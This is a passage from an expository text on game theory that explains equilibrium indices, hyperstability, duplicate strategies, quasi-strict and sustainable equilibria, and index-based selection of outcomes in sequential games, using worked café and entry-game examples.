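| Left | 31/282, 10/282, 241/282 | $+1$ |
| Centre | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | $-1$ |
| Centre | 0, 1, 0 | $+1$ |
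| Right | 11/16, 0, 5/16 | $-1$ |
| Right | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | $+1$ |

In the first row, the bonus makes Left more attractive to Ben, but Ann enters and plays Bottom with probability about $\varepsilon$. Against Bottom, Right gives Ben 1 more than Left, which offsets the bonus.

Hauk and Hurkens work out the equilibria for every combination of bonuses. For each combination, at least one of the three equilibria with index $-1$ exists, and so does at least one of the three with index $+1$. Every nearby regular game therefore has two or four equilibria close to the component, and their indices sum to zero.

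In this example Ann leaves most of her strategies unused. Pahl asks whether an equilibrium that uses every strategy can also be robust with index 0. He has shown that it cannot if the Jacobian is only one below full rank, but he believes examples exist when the rank is lower.

### Adding duplicate strategies

The component in this game survives because of the way the game is written down. Suppose we give Ben a fourth strategy, $z$, that plays Left with probability 61/81 and Centre with probability 20/81. He could already mix this way, so the new game is equivalent to the old one. But now a payoff change can reward this mixture without rewarding Left or Centre on their own.

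Give Ben a small bonus for $z$ when Ann stays out. Consider first the possible equilibria in which Ben does not play Right:

1. Middle and Bottom lose money for Ann against Left, Centre and $z$, so she plays Top or stays out.
2. Centre is worse for Ben than $z$ in both cases, so he plays Left or $z$.
3. Top pays Ann 5 against Left and 5/81 against $z$, so she always plays Top, and Ben replies with Left.

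Hauk and Hurkens also rule out every equilibrium in which Ben plays Right. Top and Left is then the only remaining equilibrium, however small the bonus is.

In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) had already argued that a good solution should not depend on whether the table lists such duplicates. They called a set of equilibria hyperstable if it survives small payoff changes in every equivalent game, and proved that every game has a hyperstable component. The index gives another proof, because duplicates do not change a component's index and at least one component has a nonzero index, since the total is $+1$.

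In their 2004 draft *Characterization of Hyperstability*, Govindan and Wilson prove that a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. Their definition requires a single bound on the size of payoff changes to work for all equivalent games, a condition now called uniform hyperstability. A nonzero index provides such a bound because the gains available on the edge of a region around the component are the same in every equivalent game.

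The proof of the converse shows why duplicates are so powerful. If a component has index 0, there are tiny bonuses that vary with the players' mixed strategies and leave no equilibrium near it. An ordinary payoff table can't contain bonuses that vary with the mixture in an arbitrary way, but a table with enough duplicates can come close:

1. Choose a fine grid of mixed strategies for each player and add each grid point as a pure strategy.
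2. Charge a tiny cost for each grid point, chosen so that the cheapest way to produce any mixture uses only neighbouring grid points.
3. Add to the payoffs at each grid point the bonus that belongs to that mixture. Between grid points, the players' randomisation averages the bonuses of the neighbours.

If equilibria remained near the component as the costs shrank to zero, their limit would be an equilibrium with the bonuses, which is impossible.

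The answer is less clear if the bound may differ from one equivalent game to another. A component with index 0 might survive in every equivalent game, but with bounds that shrink as we add duplicates. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2024) proves that this cannot happen in two-player sequential games with typical payoffs.

### Which equilibria can appear near a component?

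Barrett O'Neill proved in 1953 that small changes to a continuous map can put its fixed points almost anywhere in a component. We can choose any finite set of points in the component and give each one an integer. As long as the integers sum to the component's index, some map arbitrarily close to the original has exactly those fixed points there, with those indices. (The theorem requires at least two dimensions.)

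Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023) prove a version for equilibria in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*. Near each component, we can choose finitely many strategy combinations in which every pure strategy has positive probability, and assign each combination $+1$ or $-1$ so that the numbers for each component sum to its index. Some equivalent game, after an arbitrarily small payoff change, then has exactly the chosen combinations as its equilibria, with the assigned numbers as their indices. Here each duplicate strategy counts as the mixture it copies.

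Their example is the game with the closed loop of equilibria. One point on the loop is the equilibrium in which Ann mixes equally over strategies 1 and 3 and Ben plays 1. To make it the only equilibrium, copy Ben's strategy 1 and change the payoffs slightly, so that Ann's strategy 2 and Ben's strategies 2 and 3 become strictly dominated and the rest of the table is:

| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays the copy of 1 |
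|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays 1** | $1+\varepsilon,\ 1$ | $1,\ 1+\varepsilon$ |
| **Ann plays 3** | $1,\ -1+\varepsilon$ | $1+\varepsilon,\ -1$ |

This game works like matching pennies. Ann wants to pair 1 with 1 and 3 with the copy, while Ben wants the opposite. In the only equilibrium, which has index $+1$, each player plays each of their two strategies with probability $1/2$.

If we instead give Ben his bonuses for the same pairs as Ann, the game becomes a coordination game with three equilibria. The mixed one remains, but its index is now $-1$, and the two strict equilibria have index $+1$. The same point on the loop can therefore have index $+1$ or $-1$, depending on how we change the payoffs.

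Any equilibrium on the loop can be close to the only one that remains after a payoff change, so no single equilibrium on it is robust to every change, but the loop as a whole is.

The version of O'Neill's theorem for games allows only the indices $+1$ and $-1$, whereas the original allows any integer. Pahl's result that isolated equilibria can have any index suggests that this restriction comes from the construction used in the proof and not from games themselves, but nobody has yet proved a version for games that allows any integer.

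## How far does regularity go in choosing between equilibria?

Many games have several equilibria, so predicting play requires choosing between them. One simple rule is to discard every deficient equilibrium and keep the regular ones. If Ann and Ben gain only by meeting at café A, this rule discards the equilibrium where both go to B and keeps the one where both go to A. In the game where Top gives both players 0, and Bottom gives both 1 against Left and $-1$ against Right, it discards the line of equilibria on which Ann plays Top. It keeps the equilibrium at Bottom and Left, where both players get 1.

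Requiring regularity rules out nothing in the coordination game where each friend gets 2 from meeting at A and 1 from meeting at B. All three equilibria are regular, including the mixed one, which gives each friend only 2/3 on average. Almost all games likewise have only regular equilibria. Perfect and proper equilibrium, which test for robustness to rare mistakes, also rule out nothing in these games, because every regular equilibrium passes both tests.

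### Games in which no equilibrium passes

If every payoff is 0, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium and none is isolated, so the rule selects none of them. This does little harm, because every player is indifferent between all outcomes.

The rule does worse in the entry game where the entrant loses 1 by entering, whatever the incumbent does. The game's equilibria all lie on a line, so the rule rejects the only sensible prediction, that the entrant stays out.

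The only equilibrium of matching pennies with Cleo also fails the test, although it moves continuously when payoffs change. Van Damme argues that a satisfactory theory of how to play games must prescribe a Nash equilibrium in every game. A theory that accepted only equilibria that pass the test would have none to prescribe to these three players.

### Keeping only half of the test

A weaker rule would require only quasi-strictness, which means that every player uses all their best replies. Norde proved in 1999 that every finite two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. The theorem is hard to prove because the usual existence proofs find equilibria as fixed points of a continuous map. Such fixed points form a closed set, but quasi-strict equilibria need not. For instance, every equilibrium on the line where Ann plays Top is quasi-strict except the two endpoints.

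Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, give a simpler proof:

1. Divide Ann's mixed strategies into regions according to which of Ben's strategies are best replies, and divide Ben's in the same way. Choose a point inside each region and inside each of its edges and corners. Going from a region to one of its edges or corners, the support can only shrink and the set of best replies can only grow.
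2. For each chosen point, take the equal mixture over its support and the equal mixture over the other player's best replies to it. Extend both linearly between the chosen points, so that they vary continuously.
3. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there is a pair of strategies at which each player's support mixture equals the mixture over best replies to the other player.
4. Each of these mixtures is an average of equal mixtures over nested sets, and such an average reveals the largest and smallest sets. For example, averaging $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ and $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ gives $(5/12, 5/12, 1/6)$. The nonzero entries show the largest set and the highest entries show the smallest.
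5. Of the chosen points that make up Ann's strategy, take the one with the largest support. For Ben, take the one with the smallest. Comparing the largest sets shows that Ann uses exactly her best replies to Ben, and comparing the smallest shows the same for Ben.

Requiring quasi-strictness can still lead to a bad choice of equilibrium. In the entry game where entering always costs 1, both of the incumbent's plans are best replies, so a quasi-strict equilibrium must use both. But planning to fight is weakly dominated. This requirement therefore rules out the only perfect equilibrium, in which the incumbent plans to yield, and keeps those in which it sometimes plans to fight. Hansen and Nie point out that quasi-strict equilibria may have to use dominated strategies even in two-player games.

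With three players there may be no quasi-strict equilibrium, as in the game with Cleo. Hansen and Nie prove that deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even in zero-sum games. Brandt and Fischer, in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria*, had called the problem NP-complete. Both results can hold only if NP contains all these polynomial problems, and Hansen and Nie credit the earlier paper only with showing that the problem is NP-hard. For two players, they prove that finding a quasi-strict equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so it is no harder in this sense than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, Brandt and Fischer show that linear programming easily finds a quasi-strict equilibrium and that all such equilibria have the same support.

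### Sustainable equilibria

Choosing between regular equilibria requires another criterion. In 1996 Roger Myerson suggested thinking of most games as familiar ones, which other members of a society have played many times. An equilibrium is then a custom. Friends in one society might always meet at A and those in another always at B, but it is hard to imagine a custom under which friends miss each other four times out of nine, as they do in the mixed equilibrium.

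Josef Hofbauer turned this idea into a definition in 2000, starting from two requirements. If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium should count as sustainable. Whether an equilibrium is sustainable should also not change when we add or delete inferior replies, which are strategies with a lower payoff than a best reply against that equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore sustainable if such changes can make it the only equilibrium of the game.

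In the coordination game, we can make the equilibrium at A unique by letting Ben also go to A after betting with a stranger that Ann will be at B. He wins 3 if she is there and loses 1 if she is not:

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B | Ben goes to A and bets on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Betting always gives Ben more than going to B, so he never goes to B. Ann therefore goes to A, and Ben's best reply is to go there without betting. Betting is an inferior reply at this equilibrium because it gives him 1 instead of 2. The earlier bet on café A makes the equilibrium at B unique in the same way.

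No such addition works for the mixed equilibrium, whose index is $-1$, because adding inferior replies leaves the index unchanged and a unique equilibrium must have index $+1$. Myerson and Hofbauer conjectured that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is $+1$. Von Schemde and von Stengel proved this for two players, and Govindan, Laraki and Pahl proved it for any number in *On Sustainable Equilibria*.

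A graph shows why the condition is also sufficient. Suppose both friends go to A with probability $x$, and take a continuous map of $x$ whose fixed points are the equilibria 0, 1/3 and 1. Its graph lies above the diagonal just to the left of 1, so we can redraw the rest above the diagonal and leave 1 as the only fixed point. We cannot do the same for 1/3, because the graph lies below the diagonal just to its left. The graph cannot start below the diagonal at 0, since no probability is negative, so it must also meet the diagonal somewhere to the left of 1/3. The general proof does this redrawing in higher dimensions and then adds strategies whose payoffs reproduce the new map. The two-player proof adds at most three times as many strategies as the game already had, but the general proof gives no such bound.

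Hofbauer's definition of sustainability does not allow deleting unused best replies. If it did, then in the game where two friends gain only by meeting at A, the equilibrium in which both go to B would count as sustainable, because it would be the only equilibrium left after deleting A for both friends.

Sustainability discards $k$ of the $2k+1$ equilibria in a regular game. In the coordination game it leaves both A and B. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects one equilibrium in every game.

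### Should we dismiss equilibria with index $-1$?

McLennan argues that isolated equilibria whose index is not $+1$ do not persist in practice because they are unstable. He relies on a theorem that Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003. It concerns adjustment processes in which players never change their strategies in a direction that lowers their own payoff, and play rests only at equilibria. If an isolated equilibrium is stable under at least one such process, its index is $+1$. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is therefore not stable under any of them.

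McLennan also cites an experiment in which seven groups of eleven people each played a coordination game for 22 rounds. Every group settled on a pure equilibrium, though sometimes on one that was worse for everybody. In another experiment, James Cox and Mark Walker had pairs of firms choose how much to produce over 30 periods. In one of their games, the two equilibria in which a single firm produced everything had index $+1$, and the one in which both produced had index $-1$. Play generally converged to an equilibrium, but never to the one with index $-1$.

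This evidence is suggestive, but none of the studies was designed to test the index, and many of the runs were short. In one experiment on a game like the original café game, players who met a new partner each time had not settled on any equilibrium after 15 rounds, which neither supports nor refutes the mixed equilibrium.

The stability argument also assumes repeated play. McLennan concedes that sophisticated players who understood a gradual adjustment process would try to exploit it rather than follow it. Two strangers who play once have no such process. In the original café game, Ann prefers A as much as Ben prefers B, so a theory that treats the two players alike can recommend only the mixed equilibrium.

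An index of $+1$ does not guarantee stability either. In the game where two players each get 10 if they choose the same option out of three, the equilibrium that mixes equally over all three has index $+1$, so it is sustainable. But if both players shift slightly towards the same option, their common payoff rises, and any process that follows payoffs leads them away from the equilibrium.

McLennan describes a stronger counterexample by Balkenborg and Vermeulen. Three players each choose heads or tails, and everyone gets 1 unless all three choose the same side, in which case everyone gets 0. In one set of equilibria, one player always chooses heads, another always chooses tails, and the third does anything. These equilibria form a closed ring on which everybody always gets 1. In the only other equilibrium, all three toss fair coins, with an expected payoff of 3/4. This equilibrium is regular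 and has index $+1$, so both regularity and sustainability select it and reject the ring, even though only the ring attracts nearby play.

McLennan's principle avoids this mistake by comparing a component's index with its Euler characteristic, a number that depends on the component's shape and equals 1 for a point or a line segment and 0 for a ring. The ring here has index 0, which matches its Euler characteristic, so the principle allows it to be stable. The fair-coin equilibrium also passes even though it is unstable, so the principle cannot identify every unstable equilibrium.

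McLennan does not regard the principle as a law without exceptions, and equilibria that it rejects may sometimes persist. In experiments on games like the beer-quiche game, Brandts and Holt induced play of an equilibrium with index 0 by adjusting the payoffs and conditions. Anderson and Camerer later extended one of these experiments to 30 rounds and found that some players kept deviating, which suggests that play might eventually have left that equilibrium.

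Outside regular games, sustainability can also select nothing. *On Sustainable Equilibria* gives a three-player game with two isolated equilibria, one mixed with index $-1$ and one pure with index $+2$. Only the mixed equilibrium is regular, so regularity selects the equilibrium that the index argument rules out. To guarantee that something is always selected, Govindan, Laraki and Pahl propose selecting all components with a positive index.

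### Choosing whole outcomes in sequential games

In a sequential game, a regular equilibrium has to reach every decision point, so most of the interesting equilibria are not regular. But for typical payoffs, all equilibria in a component lead to the same outcome, so we can choose between outcomes instead of equilibria.

Pahl and Pimienta illustrate this with a game that we can tell as another café story. Ann can stay at home, which gives both friends 2, or go out. If she goes out, they choose cafés without seeing each other's choice:

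| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Ann going out and both choosing A is a strict equilibrium with index $+1$. In all other equilibria she stays at home because Ben would go to B with probability at least 1/3. These equilibria form one component, and its index must be 0.

Reasoning backwards from the end does not eliminate staying at home, because both going to B is an equilibrium once Ann is out. Pahl and Pimienta nevertheless show that this outcome is not hyperstable, which means that a small payoff change in some equivalent game removes it:

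1. After Ann has gone out, two equilibria would justify staying at home: both going to B, with index $+1$, and a mixed one in which Ben goes to B with probability 3/4, with index $-1$.
2. These indices cancel. By adding duplicate strategies to the café game and altering its payoffs, we can therefore obtain a version with no equilibrium in which Ben chooses B often enough to keep Ann at home.
3. With a tiny probability, let chance put the friends in the altered café game. Ann sees whether this has happened, but Ben does not.
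4. Suppose Ann still stays at home in the ordinary case. If Ben has to choose a café, he knows that chance has put them in the altered game. But that game has no equilibrium in which he goes to B often enough to keep Ann at home, so she would want to go out.

An intuitive argument also supports this conclusion. Going out to café B gives Ann at most 1, less than the 2 she gets at home, so if she is out, Ben should expect her at A.

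Pahl and Pimienta prove that, in two-player sequential games with typical payoffs, an outcome's component is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero. An analyst can therefore compute the index instead of checking all the equivalent games. In the entry game where an entrant always loses 1, all the equilibria form a single component with index $+1$, so this rule selects staying out, whereas regularity selected nothing.

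Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, report that Pahl and Pimienta have since extended the theorem to any number of players. Their own paper starts from three axioms about the sets of equilibria that a theory selects:

- Each selected set contains an equilibrium in which players choose optimally at every decision point, allowing for small mistakes by others.
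- Adding weakly dominated strategies that are irrelevant to the original players' decisions does not change the selection.
- Adding players whose choices are irrelevant in the same sense does not change it either.

They prove that in typical sequential games, any theory that satisfies these axioms selects only outcomes that are stable in the sense of Jean-François Mertens. A stable set still has equilibria close to it when each player has to choose every strategy with some tiny probability. Stronger versions of the two axioms about additions lead instead to the components with nonzero index.

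Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because a component with nonzero index can include dominated strategies. In the entry game where entering always costs 1, the component contains equilibria in which the incumbent plans to fight. If the entrant has to enter with some tiny probability, the incumbent strictly prefers to yield, so only the equilibrium in which it plans to yield is stable. Both rules predict that the entrant stays out, but stability also rules out the implausible plan to fight. The conditions for stability are hard to check, and Govindan and Wilson suggest using simpler tests first, such as eliminating dominated strategies.

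### A condition of rationality, or a caution for modellers?

Theorists disagree about why robustness should matter. Van Damme treats equilibrium selection as a search for a theory of rational play that all players could know and still want to follow. On this view, a good equilibrium satisfies conditions that any rational player would accept. Kohlberg and Mertens drew such conditions from the theory of individual decisions, and Govindan and Wilson do the same by requiring that adding irrelevant options not change the choice.

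McLennan gives a different reason. A model leaves out most of the real situation, so its predictions should not depend on small details. He proves that if a complicated game has payoffs close enough to those of a simple one, the index of a component of the simple game equals the total index of the corresponding equilibria in the complicated game. A modeller can therefore rely on the index computed from the simple game even though its payoffs are inexact.

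Regularity fits McLennan's reason better. Players who know their payoffs exactly have no obvious reason to care what would happen in a slightly different game. They should avoid the corner at B because going to B is weakly dominated. In the game with Cleo, following the only equilibrium is rational, even though that equilibrium is deficient.

An equilibrium can also be robust to small errors in the payoffs and still rely on irrational behaviour. In the entry game where the entrant gains by entering if the incumbent yields, no small change to the payoffs at the game's endings eliminates the equilibria in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight. Yet an incumbent that faced entry would do worse by fighting than by yielding.

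The sharpest conflict concerns Hauk and Hurkens's component with index 0, which survives every small payoff change in the game as written, but not every such change once Ben has a duplicate strategy. A modeller who worries only about errors in the listed payoffs should keep this component, but one who believes that redundant options cannot matter to rational players has to discard it.
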